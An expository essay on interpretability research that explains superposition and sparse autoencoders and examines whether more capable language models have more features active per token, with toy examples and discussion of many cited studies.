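# Whether more capable language models have more features active at once, and what that would mean for sparse autoencoders

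## Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts a person can understand. It is one of the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. The method assumes that a language model uses only a few concepts at any one word, though it may have a vast number to draw on. Language models have become far more capable since researchers first applied the method to them in 2023, and it is not clear whether they still use so few concepts at once.

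### The activation vector

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a list of numbers, the activation vector, and every layer changes that list by adding to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update for layer ℓ roughly as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}$$

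Attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each token's vector separately. Each adds its output to the token's vector, and this running total is called the residual stream. The number of entries in the vector is the width, d. In GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, d is 768.

The individual numbers in the vector seldom mean anything to a person. In the residual stream there is no reason they should, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match would give a model that behaves identically. Neurons inside an MLP have more reason to be interpretable, because each has its own nonlinear function, but some still respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small one-layer model that responded to a mixture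 of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

### Features as directions

Most work therefore looks for directions in the space of activation vectors instead of single coordinates. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents: that the text is in Arabic script, say, or that someone in it is sad. Under the linear representation hypothesis each feature has a fixed direction $w_i$, and the activation vector x is approximately a weighted sum of them:

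$$x \approx f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_m w_m$$

Here m is the number of features the layer can represent across all inputs, and $f_i$ is the strength of feature i on this token, which is zero if the feature is absent. The active count, k, is the number of nonzero strengths.

There are decent reasons to believe that models represent features as something like directions. In word embeddings (the vectors a model assigns to words before any processing), subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". And a neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can detect a feature stored as a direction in a single step, which it could not do if the feature were encoded in a more complicated way.

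The hypothesis has a strong version, that all features are directions, and a weak version, that some are. The strong version is doubtful. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) lists counterexamples, including language models that represent the days of the week on a circle, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong claim "almost certainly false" for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Many features are still close enough to linear for the sum above to be a useful approximation, but the count k depends on that approximation.

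### Superposition

A space of d dimensions has room for at most d mutually perpendicular directions. If a layer had no more features than that, each could have a direction to itself, and reading one would never disturb another. Superposition is the case where m is larger than d. It is possible because the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d. The price is interference. To read feature i, take the dot product of the activation vector with that feature's direction (assumed here to have length 1):

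$$w_i \cdot x = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j$$

The first term is the correct value, and the remaining terms are error. Absent features have $f_j = 0$ and add nothing to the error, so the error depends on how many other features are active and how much their directions overlap with $w_i$.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows this with three features in two dimensions. Their directions lie in a plane at 120° to one another, so each pair has a dot product of −½. The readout takes the dot product and then applies a ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero. If each active feature has strength 1, the readings are as follows.

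| Active features | Where the vector lands | Readings after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| first only | on the first direction | 1, 0, 0 |
| first and second | opposite the third direction | ½, ½, 0 |
| all three | at the origin | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature active, recovery is exact. With two, the readout identifies the right pair but halves both strengths, and if one feature were more than twice as strong as the other, the readout would miss the weaker one. A better decoder could still recover the pair, because no other combination of one or two features with positive strengths produces the same vector. With all three active, the vector is the same as for an empty input, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

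In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) used artificial data to test whether a network would learn such an arrangement through training. They generated lists of features, setting each feature to zero with probability S and otherwise giving it a random value between 0 and 1. A tiny network had to compress the list into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it through a ReLU, with heavier penalties for errors on the more important features.

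With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on S. When all five features were always active, the network represented only the two most important, in perpendicular directions. At S = 80%, with an average of one feature active at once, it represented four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At S = 90%, with an average of 0.5 features active at once, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

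The mathematics behind this is fairly simple. One can split the network's total loss by how many features are active:

$$L = S^m E_0 + (1-S)\,S^{m-1} E_1 + \dots + (1-S)^m E_m$$

where $E_j$ collects the losses on inputs with exactly j active features. When S is close to 1, only the first two terms matter much. With a single feature active, the ReLU deletes any negative interference at no cost, and a small negative bias can remove weak positive interference too. With several active, the interferences add up, and the active features suffer from them as well.

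The tradeoff is easiest to see with two features stored in one dimension, pointing in opposite directions. Suppose each is on with probability p, independently, and has strength 1 when it is on. The ReLU readout fails only when both are on. Shi and colleagues give the expected total error as 2p², compared with p for storing one feature perfectly and ignoring the other. At p = 0.1, storing both reduces the error from 0.1 to 0.02, but at p = 0.5 the two errors are equal.

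In these experiments m stays fixed while S varies, so the number of features active per input, k, and the active fraction, k/m, rise and fall together. A real model that learns many new features could have more features active at once while the fraction falls. Limits on how many features a layer can store, such as those in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), depend on the count k.

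It is uncertain how far any of this carries over to language models. Elhage and colleagues themselves called it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Superposition would produce polysemantic neurons, but they are weak evidence for it because they have other causes too. When Bricken and colleagues forced networks to use a single neuron at a time, which rules out superposition, they still got polysemantic neurons. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

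### The sparse autoencoder

If superposition holds, the language model (the subject model) has features whose directions are unknown. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to learn these directions from examples. To do this, they run a large amount of text through the subject model, record the activation vectors at one layer, and train the autoencoder to reproduce each vector from a few entries in a large dictionary. The entries are called latents, and the number of latents is the dictionary size, n. A latent may not match a feature of the subject model, and much of the difficulty in this area comes from treating the two as the same thing.

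The encoder turns the activation vector into n latent values, most of them zero:

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

The decoder gives each latent a direction $v_i$ and adds up the active ones, along with a constant vector b:

$$\hat{x} = b + z_1 v_1 + z_2 v_2 + \dots + z_n v_n$$

Apart from b, this has the same form as the sum over features, with latents in place of features. Training minimises a loss with two parts:

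$$\text{loss} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \cdot \text{(penalty for using many latents)}$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second enforces sparsity, with λ setting its weight. The sparsity term is needed because n is larger than d, so there are generally infinitely many combinations of latents that reproduce x exactly. Favoring combinations that use few latents narrows the choice.

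Finding the sparsest combination exactly is computationally intractable in general, so the encoder approximates it in one pass. Bricken and colleagues saw some merit in this weakness, because a stronger algorithm might recover features that the subject model itself cannot access.

Low error and few active latents do not prove that the latents are the model's features. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) points out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent per token. Such a dictionary would have a latent for every possible vector, so it would explain nothing about the model.

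### How the trainer sets L0

L0 is the average number of latents active per token. The encoder's σ and the penalty in the loss determine L0, and four designs are common.

The oldest design uses a plain ReLU and an L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latent values. Penalising the number of active latents (L0) would be more direct, but that number changes only in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and ordinary gradient descent can't optimise it. With an L1 penalty, the trainer chooses the penalty's weight, λ, and can measure the resulting L0 only after training. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used λ = 5 on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and got fewer than 300 active latents per token, with reconstructions that explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The L1 penalty also falls when active latents take lower values, so the autoencoder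 underestimates how strongly each one is present, an effect called shrinkage.

TopK, the design Gao and colleagues adopted, drops the penalty altogether. It keeps the K largest latent values on each token and sets the others to zero, so L0 equals K exactly, on a trivial token as much as on a complicated one. (That K is a setting of the autoencoder. It has no necessary connection with k, the subject model's own active count.)

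*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) loosens this limit by applying it to a whole batch instead of to each token. For a batch of 4,096 tokens, the autoencoder keeps the 4,096 × K largest values across all the tokens, so L0 averages K but can vary from token to token. After training, a single threshold replaces the batch rule. In the paper's test, some tokens used one latent and others more than 80. The cluster at the low end came from the marker that opens each text, which carries little information.

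*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced JumpReLU autoencoders, which give each latent its own learned threshold. Values below the threshold become zero and values above it pass through unchanged, which avoids shrinkage. The penalty is directly on the number of active latents. Because that number changes in jumps, training uses a smoothed estimate of the gradient near each threshold. L0 then depends on both λ and the learned thresholds. To get a particular L0, researchers used to train several autoencoders with different values of λ and choose the one with the closest L0. More recent code lets them set a target L0. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), for example, adjusts the penalty automatically during training until L0 reaches the target, for both L1 and JumpReLU autoencoders.

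In all four designs, then, L0 depends on what the trainer chooses. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained JumpReLU autoencoders on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, with target L0s of 80 and 160. Doubling the target barely changed the share of variance explained, but feeding the reconstruction back into the model generally damaged its predictions less. These runs do not identify a correct value of L0, if one exists.

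Dictionary size can also mislead, because many latents never fire. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it didn't fire over ten million tokens. By that test, about 2% of latents were dead in their one-million-latent dictionary, 35% in the four-million one and 65% in the 34-million one, which left the largest with roughly 12 million live latents. Better training can greatly reduce the share of dead latents. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% when they took no precautions, but only 7% in a 16-million-latent autoencoder for GPT-4, after they initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error.

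### One token taken apart

Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet the unfinished text "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels" and looked at the latents from their one-million-entry dictionary. Two stood out for their effect on whether the model continued with "sad" or "happy". One fires when somebody expresses a need to be alone, and was active from the word "alone" onwards. The other fires on sadness and grief, and was active on "John feels". For the last token the decomposition therefore looks something like

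$$x \approx b + z_1 v_{\text{wants to be alone}} + z_2 v_{\text{sadness}} + \text{(other active latents)}$$

If setting a latent's value to zero changes the model's prediction, the model's later layers use that latent's direction. Other latents active in the same text were more ordinary, such as one for "be" in phrases like "want to be" and one for the word "alone". The two latents in the formula are among the easiest to interpret of those active, which could number a couple of hundred, judging by this autoencoder's average.

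The latents in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary are not an inventory of the model's features. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for Arabic script that did not fire on the prefix "al-", where a second Arabic latent fired instead. A third fired on the first half of characters that the model splits into two tokens. The autoencoder cannot show whether the model has one feature for Arabic script or several. Dictionaries also have gaps. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but the 34-million-entry dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them.

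Papers in this field use the same letters for different things (*Toy Models of Superposition*, for instance, uses m for the number of dimensions), so it helps to define them here.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| d | width | dimensions of the activation vector |
| m | total features | features the layer can represent across all inputs |
| k | active count | features present at once in one activation vector |
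| k/m | active fraction | share of all features present at once |
| n | dictionary size | latents in the sparse autoencoder |
| L0 | | average number of latents active per token |

The value of d is public for an open model, and whoever trains the autoencoder chooses n and controls L0, but nobody can observe m or k directly. Everything above depends on k, because a layer can hold more features than dimensions, and an autoencoder can separate them, only if few are active at once. Does k grow as models become more capable, and if so, do sparse autoencoders still work?

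## What it means to count the features active at once

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of the word "Canada", where a model's activation vector might be a sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C", "noun" and so on. The active count, k, is the number of directions in that sum. In a toy model, the experimenter chooses the active features, so k is easy to count. For real language models, researchers report several similar-sounding numbers that are easy to mistake for k.

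| Quantity | What one counts | Over what |
|---|---|---|
| active count, k | features of the model with nonzero strength | one activation vector |
| L0 | autoencoder latents with nonzero value | an average over tokens |
| active neurons | neurons with nonzero output | one token, in one layer or all of them |
| components needed | parts one must keep for a behaviour to survive | one behaviour, usually across many layers |
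| effective number of features, F | latents, weighted by how much they are used | a whole sample of text |

### How the other numbers differ from k

L0 can differ from k even when the trainer sets it perfectly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a toy model with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. An autoencoder with 25 latents can learn at most half of the 50, ideally the 25 most frequent, of which only 7.6 were active on average. The autoencoder's latents were cleanest at an L0 near 7.6 rather than 11.

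L0 is also an average. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) uses k in its capacity theorems for the maximum number of nonzero features on any input. The tokens with the most active features could gain even more without any change in a model's L0.

The number of active neurons depends on how features align with neurons. One feature whose direction has a positive entry for every neuron can activate all of them, and several features can activate the same polysemantic neuron. So changes in neuron activity are at best indirect evidence about k.

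Researchers who study circuits, the parts of a model that together carry out a particular task, count the components a behaviour needs. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) counts neurons. The neurons it lists range from layer 2 to layer 28 and include one that fires on the word "hot" and its variants and another that fires on the unit °C. This kind of count excludes features that are active but irrelevant to the task.

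Some researchers instead count the directions that account for most of the variance in a model's activations. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that one or two directions covered 50–90% of the variance in the middle layers of some models, while others needed hundreds. The difference came from a few coordinates with very large values. Activations in Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the models with a low count, reached about 8,000, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. Qwen's low count therefore doesn't mean that it has only two features.

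The entropy-based number needs a definition. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, run a sample of text through a network and its autoencoder and compute each latent's share of all the activation in the sample:

$$p_i = \frac{\text{total activation of latent } i}{\text{total activation of all latents}}$$

The effective number of features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

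$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Two latents with equal shares give F = 2. If one has 90% of the activation and the other 10%, F is about 1.4. Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the number of neurons the layer would need to encode its features without interference, so F/d measures superposition. In one MLP layer of Pythia-70M, a small open model, 21,000 latents fired somewhere in the sample and F was 5,600. (A figure caption in the same paper has 10,000 for that layer.)

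F is closer to an estimate of the total number of features, m, and gives almost no information about k. If a dictionary has 1,000 latents that all get equal use, F is 1,000 whether each token activates one of them or a hundred, because each latent's share of the use is the same in both cases. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) distinguishes the two ideas by reporting both L0 per input and the share of latents that had been idle for the last ten million tokens, which was under 0.025%.

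F also has limits as an estimate of m. On a small artificial task, Bereska and colleagues found that F leveled off as the dictionary grew if the sparsity penalty was strong enough, but kept growing if the penalty was weak. They recommend comparing F between networks measured under identical settings rather than treating it as a literal count.

Their experiments with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, suggest how much the number of features can differ from the number of neurons. F fell by up to half as they raised the dropout rate. They attribute this to the network spreading each feature over several neurons so that it survives when some are off, which leaves room for fewer features.

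### Count against fraction

Suppose a layer of one model has 10,000 features, of which 100 are active at a typical token, and a layer of a more capable model has 1,000,000, of which 300 are active. The number of active features has tripled, while the fraction active has fallen from 1% to 0.03%.

The claim that "effective sparsity rises with capability" is therefore ambiguous. "Toy Models of Superposition" defines sparsity as the probability that a feature is absent, and by that definition it rises from 99% in the first model to 99.97% in the second. Papers on sparse autoencoders usually measure sparsity by the number of active units, where fewer means sparser, and by that measure the second model is *less* sparse.

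The number of features active at once matters more directly than the total for reading out a single feature. In the first model, 99 other features can interfere, and in the second, 299 can. The total matters only indirectly, because a layer that stores more features has to pack their directions more closely.

The average count of active features is the sum, over all features, of the probability that each is present. If the old features keep their frequencies, new ones always raise the average count, but rare ones raise it very little. To raise it from 100 to 300, the 990,000 new features in the example would each have to appear about once in 4,950 tokens on average. If they are much rarer, the count hardly changes. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) ran a simulation in which the frequency of the i-th most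 common feature is proportional to $i^{-1.5}$. Under that rule, going from the 10,000 most common features to the million most common would raise the average count by less than 1%. They assumed this rule for the simulation and say they do not know how frequencies are distributed in real models.

### Composite features

The examples so far assume a definite list of features. Suppose a model represents two properties, A and B, which are independent and each present half the time. One dictionary has a latent for each. Another has three latents, for "A and B", "A only" and "B only".

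| Input | Probability | Active in {A, B} | Active in {A and B, A only, B only} |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | ¼ | 0 | 0 |
| A only | ¼ | 1 | 1 |
| B only | ¼ | 1 | 1 |
| both | ¼ | 2 | 1 |
| average | | 1.0 | 0.75 |

Both dictionaries can reproduce the activations perfectly if A and B have fixed strengths. L0 is a quarter lower for the second dictionary, even though the model is the same.

A sparsity penalty favours the second dictionary. *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* (Till, 2024) makes this argument about the L1 penalty. If A and B have perpendicular directions and strength 1, two separate latents have a total value of 2 when both properties are present, whereas a single latent pointing between them has a value of √2. Till also noted that a dictionary of limited size may have no latents left for a rare feature if it uses them for common combinations.

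Till's main evidence is the way latents split as dictionaries grow. In a dictionary of 512 latents, Bricken and colleagues found one for the word "the" in mathematical prose. In a dictionary of 16,384, they found separate latents for "the" in complex analysis and "the" in topology and abstract algebra. They suspected that the model itself has many such narrow features and that small dictionaries summarise them. Till thinks it more likely that the model has separate features for "the", for mathematics and for topology, and that the autoencoder invents the combinations. "The" in a topology textbook could therefore be one active feature on Bricken and colleagues' view, but it would be three on Till's.

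Composites do not always give fewer active latents. If two groups of nine features each have three active, a dictionary of the 18 individual features has 6 active latents, while a dictionary of the 81 pairs, with one member from each group, has 9. But being sparser here doesn't make the individual features the model's features either. The pairs might be more convenient for later layers to compute with, and an autoencoder trained on only one layer's activations has no information about that.

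Common definitions of "feature" don't settle how to count features. Garg and colleagues define a feature as any function that assigns a number to a text, independently of any model, so "A and B" counts as a feature just as A does. Till's rough definition is narrower. It requires a true feature to be a direction for a reasonably distinct concept, to change the model's output in an understandable way when it is changed, and to be in its "most atomic form". Interventions can test the second condition. The third is much harder to test, because pushing the model along a composite direction will often have an understandable effect too.

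### Weak activations

Counting active features also requires a rule for when a feature is active. With many overlapping feature directions, the readout for an absent feature is rarely exactly zero, so the rule has to be a threshold.

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) checked how much this matters for one JumpReLU autoencoder, on layer 31 of Google's Gemma-3-27B. On average, 22.4 latents were active per text. The median active latent was at 1.67 times its threshold, and 11.6% were within 10% of it. Dropping those borderline cases would lower the average to about 20, so the count is fairly robust to small changes in the rule. It is less clear that the thresholds themselves were right, since a different sparsity penalty would have produced different ones. One rule also may not suit every latent. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained an autoencoder with an L0 of 750 on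 Gemma 2 2B, a small open Google model, they suspected that some latents were firing too often and others too rarely.

Weighting latents by their strength softens the cut-off. The entropy formula works for a single token as well as for a whole sample, if $p_i$ is latent i's share of the activation on that token. Suppose two latents have the value 10 and twenty have the value 0.5. A plain count gives 22, the entropy formula gives about 8.1, and a related measure, $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, gives about 4.4. I don't think any of these is the one correct measure, but a comparison between models has to use the same one for every model.

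### Latents that are active much of the time

Many autoencoders have some "dense" latents, which fire on more than 10% of tokens and sometimes on more than half. Researchers had suspected that these were artefacts of autoencoder training. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this on Gemma 2 2B by removing the directions of the dense latents from the model's activations and training a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned hardly any dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, the new autoencoder still learned dense ones, so the dense signal comes from the subject model.

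Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of these latents. Some track position within a sentence, which is relevant at every token because it helps predict when the sentence will end. Others track whether the current word is a noun, verb or other content word, and others promote next tokens that start with a particular letter.

A few dense latents can make up a noticeable part of L0. Layer 25 had about 105 dense latents, since the 21 first-letter latents among them made up a fifth of the total. Each fires on more than a tenth of tokens, so together they add more than ten to L0, while a latent that fires once in 100,000 tokens adds only 0.00001.

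They are also hard to count. Many come in pairs that point in opposite directions, so each latent covers half of one line. The model may have a single feature there that is always present, with a strength that can be positive or negative. The rule that a feature is zero when absent doesn't mean much for a feature that is always present.

Other pairs seem to change meaning from text to text. In one text, a pair in layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another it separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues pushed the model along these directions and asked a second language model which side the continuation resembled. The answer was unclear 4% of the time when the examples came from the same text and 71% of the time when they came from other texts. They could not rule out that the pair has a general meaning that is hard to describe.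 If it doesn't, a list of features with fixed meanings is incomplete.

### Features with several dimensions

Some language models represent the days of the week on a circle. We could count this as one feature because there is one circle, two because a point on the circle has two coordinates, or seven because there are seven days.

Michaud and colleagues count a circle as one feature. They treat an activation as a sum of features, each with its own subspace, which may have several dimensions. A feature is active if its component in that subspace is not zero. Each latent in an ordinary sparse autoencoder has only a single direction, so the autoencoder needs several latents to cover the circle. With four, pointing up, down, left and right, most points need two active latents. With 24, each latent can cover a short arc, and one active latent is nearly enough, so L0 can fall as the dictionary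 grows even though the feature stays the same. When Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders on an artificial circle, the loss kept falling slowly as more latents divided the circle more finely.

A feature of this kind could use up a large part of a dictionary. In one simulation, where only the most common feature was of this kind, an autoencoder with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. But the result depends on the feature's shape. For artificial features whose distance from the centre also varied, the loss levelled off early and extra latents went elsewhere. Michaud and colleagues left open which case is closer to real models.

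### Per token, per layer or over a whole context

Features interfere only if they are in the same activation vector, so the count that limits capacity is the number of features active at one token in one layer. Adding the counts from different layers would count many features more than once. In Gemma 2 2B, for instance, the dense latents span largely the same directions from layer 10 to layer 22.

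The number of features active over a whole text can differ greatly from the number active per token. If 100 features are active at each of 1,000 tokens, the text as a whole could use as few as 100 features, if they are always the same ones, or as many as 100,000, if they never repeat. A model that reads longer documents will use more features per document even if k stays the same. For the same reason, the 22.4 latents per text in Gemma-3-27B are not comparable with an L0 per token.

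### Capability against size

Capability is how well a model performs tasks. Parameter count, width, training data and post-training (the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant) all affect it, but each might also affect k in ways unrelated to capability. For example, greater width allows more features to be active at the same level of interference, so k could rise with width even if performance didn't improve.

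Most of the available comparisons vary model size. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) measured the share of latents that each respond to one particular token. This share falls to about a third of its previous value with each tenfold increase in parameters. Larger models may therefore represent more abstract things, but the share doesn't measure how many features are active at once. It also depends on the size of the autoencoder's dictionary. In GPT-2 Small, it rose from 0.8% to 1.48% when the dictionary grew from 4 to 32 times the model's width. A study whose dictionaries were larger relative to width for some models than for others could find a trend for that reason alone.

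Researchers can separate width from capability to some extent, because models with similar parameter counts perform about equally well over a wide range of shapes. A model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of a model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. Comparing such models would show how k depends on width when capability is nearly constant, but researchers would have to train them specifically for this comparison.

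Researchers can compare released models of different sizes from a family that shares its training data, or a base model with its post-trained version, which has the same width and parameter count. They can also compare stages of a single training run. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) did this for Ling-mini between 5 and 20 trillion training tokens. The model's largest activation rose by a factor of 1.34. A study of k could use the same design, but would count active features instead of measuring the size of activations.

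A more capable model does not necessarily have more features active per token. It may solve harder problems by writing a longer chain of reasoning, which adds tokens. It may also replace many features with a few better ones. Bereska and colleagues trained a small network on addition modulo 53. The network first memorised the answers, then abruptly began to get unseen sums right. F dropped sharply at that moment, while width and parameter count stayed constant.

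## The argument that more capable models have more features active at once

Nobody seems to have argued in print that the number of active features, k, rises with capability. In *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*, Burget (2024) noted that the usual rule of thumb was an L0 of 20 to 100, while Anthropic had reported averages of up to 300 for Claude 3 Sonnet. Interpretability researcher Joseph Bloom commented under the post that the "true L0" might be very high and that the right value might depend on the model's size or the length of the text, but that it was not obvious whether L0 should be higher or lower. Nobody seems to have denied the claim outright either. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* appeals to the intuition that "any given piece of text only expresses a small fraction of possible concepts", but that concerns the fraction of features that are active, which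 can fall while k rises.

The argument below is therefore a reconstruction. It has four steps:

1. A more capable model extracts more distinct facts from the same text.
2. It represents those facts as separate features.
3. It holds many of those features in the same activation vector, at one token and one layer.
4. The benefit of having them there outweighs the interference they cause.

If all four hold, k rises, but if any fails, k could stay level or fall, even in a model that can represent far more features in total. The example is a made-up headline, "Rovers sack Hale after fifth straight defeat".

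### More facts from the same text

A weak model might infer little more than that the headline is about sport and that somebody lost. A stronger one could infer that Hale is the manager, since clubs rarely sack a player over a run of results. It could also infer from "sack" that the writer is probably British and the sport probably football, and that the club now needs a temporary replacement. Each of these inferences helps predict the rest of the article, so training rewards a model for making them.

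Some evidence that more capable models have more features active at once comes from how predictions improve with scale. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) proposes that models learn separate skills, or "quanta", and that larger models learn more of them. If a prediction depended on only one skill, the error on that token should drop once, at the size where the model learns the skill. The paper tested this on Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion non-embedding parameters, using about ten million tokens of text. On most tokens the error fell at several sizes, which suggests that several skills contribute to a single prediction.

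The paper acknowledges that learning may not come in discrete units, that larger models may replace old skills instead of adding to them, and that some of the drops could be noise because there was only one training run per size. Skills also differ from features, so a larger model might detect "manager" in more of the right places, or estimate its strength more accurately, without having any additional feature active.

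The main objection is that few facts about a short text help to predict what comes next. Many things are true of a seven-word headline, but once a model represents the few that help, it gains nothing by representing more. Many earlier details may still matter at the end of a long document, so k, the number of features active at once, could depend more strongly on capability there.

The additional things that larger models learn may also be mostly rare. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that factual recall improves with both model size and how often a topic appears, so a larger model's extra knowledge probably concerns topics that most texts never mention. How much the extra features add to k depends on how quickly frequency falls from common features to rare ones. Under *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, the measured scaling of the Pythia models implies that the i-th most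 common skill is used with a frequency proportional to $i^{-1.083}$. If features followed that rule, and the old ones kept their frequencies, going from the 10,000 most common to the million most common would raise the average k by about 25%. The same paper also estimated the exponent by grouping tokens that seemed to use the same skill, and got 1.24, which gives a rise of about 7%. It puts the uncertainty in the 1.24 estimate at 0.2 or more, so these figures are rough, but in both cases a hundredfold increase in features raises k only modestly.

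### One feature per fact, or one for several

If the stronger model does find more facts in the headline, it could give each fact its own feature or use one specific feature to cover several. The table gives hypothetical lists of the features that might be active at the word "defeat" in each case.

| Weak model | Strong model, separate features | Strong model, combined features |
|---|---|---|
| headline; sport; football | headline; sport; football; British writer | British newspaper headline about football |
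| defeat; run of results; dismissal | defeat; run of results; dismissal; Hale is the manager; the defeats caused the sacking | manager sacked after a losing run |
| | club needs a temporary replacement | club needs a temporary replacement |
| | club statement likely to follow | club statement likely to follow |
| **6 active** | **11 active** | **4 active** |

The strong model has the same information in the second and third columns, and more than the weak model has. Yet k nearly doubles in one column and falls by a third in the other. The total number of features, m, would grow either way, but probably more with combined features, because there are so many possible combinations. To distinguish 30 sports, 20 kinds of event and 50 countries, a model needs 100 separate features, with three active per story. If it had one feature for every combination, it would need 30,000, with one active per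 story.

A model would probably not combine everything, because most of the 30,000 combinations would hardly ever occur in training, and a model with separate features can handle a combination that did not occur there. Combined features make most sense for things that often occur together, as dismissals and losing runs do in football. A model may also keep both separate and combined features, because some later layer needs only the information that the topic is football. If all the features in the last two columns were active, the headline would have 13 active features, counting the two that appear in both columns once.

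*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) provides some evidence from real models. It used classifiers to detect more than 100 properties of text from small sets of neurons in seven Pythia models, which ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some factual properties had a dedicated neuron only in the larger models, which fits the idea that scale brings new features. Other features seemed to split. A small model might have one neuron for text in capital letters, while a large one has different neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting online. Such splitting raises m but need not raise k. A given word is usually in capitals for one reason, so one specific feature is active in place of the general one. If the general feature remains as well, two features are active instead of one.

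The same paper found separate neurons for a person's gender and for whether the person is alive. It suggests that a model would more naturally represent "living female soccer player" with three features than with one. This favours separate features, at least for properties that combine as freely as these.

In another of its experiments, fixing a single French-language neuron at zero raised the error on French text by 8% in the smallest model, but a similar intervention in the largest raised it by only 0.2%. The larger model must have other ways to register that a text is French. This result is harder to interpret because those could be additional features or the same feature spread over more neurons.

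Sparse autoencoders are analogous in that they can also replace general latents with composite ones, such as the "red circle" latent in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026). In practice, larger dictionaries seem to add latents that capture new information as well as composites. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask sorted the latents of larger dictionaries into those that carry new information and those that only represent more sparsely what the smaller dictionary already captured. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) found that larger autoencoders keep about as many coarse latents as smaller ones and add a long tail of specific ones.

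The analogy is loose because the subject model stays the same and only the dictionary grows. A language model's training also has no sparsity term, so any pressure to combine features has to come from interference.

### At the same token and layer

Even if a model has eleven separate features for the headline, they need not all be active in one vector. Attention can retrieve information from earlier tokens, so "Hale is the manager" could stay at the token "Hale" until it is relevant to a later token. Different features can also be active at different layers, with early layers identifying words and later ones choosing a continuation. But features may still accumulate. The model computes each prediction from the vector at a single token, so any information used in the prediction has to reach that token eventually. Each layer also adds to the residual stream, so a feature stays there unless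 a later component removes it.

An appendix to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) has the closest thing to a count of active features by model size. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The right continuation is "an accountant", so a model has to represent the noun before it can choose between "a" and "an". They used transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that predict an MLP's output from its input through a few active latents. They then counted the latents that were active at the last word and related to the coming noun. They considered a latent related if it made the noun more likely, or if the noun appeared in at least five of the ten texts that activated it most.

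The two smallest models had very few such latents active. The 4-billion and 8-billion models had many when they answered "an" correctly and notably fewer when they got it wrong. The 14-billion model had many in both cases. Setting these latents to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying their values by five helped models that had failed. So the larger models held additional content at that position, namely a word they had not yet written.

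However, this count includes only latents for the coming noun, so an increase doesn't rule out a decrease in other latents. It also adds up latents from different layers, which can count one feature several times. Each model has its own transcoders, which may differ in how finely they split features.

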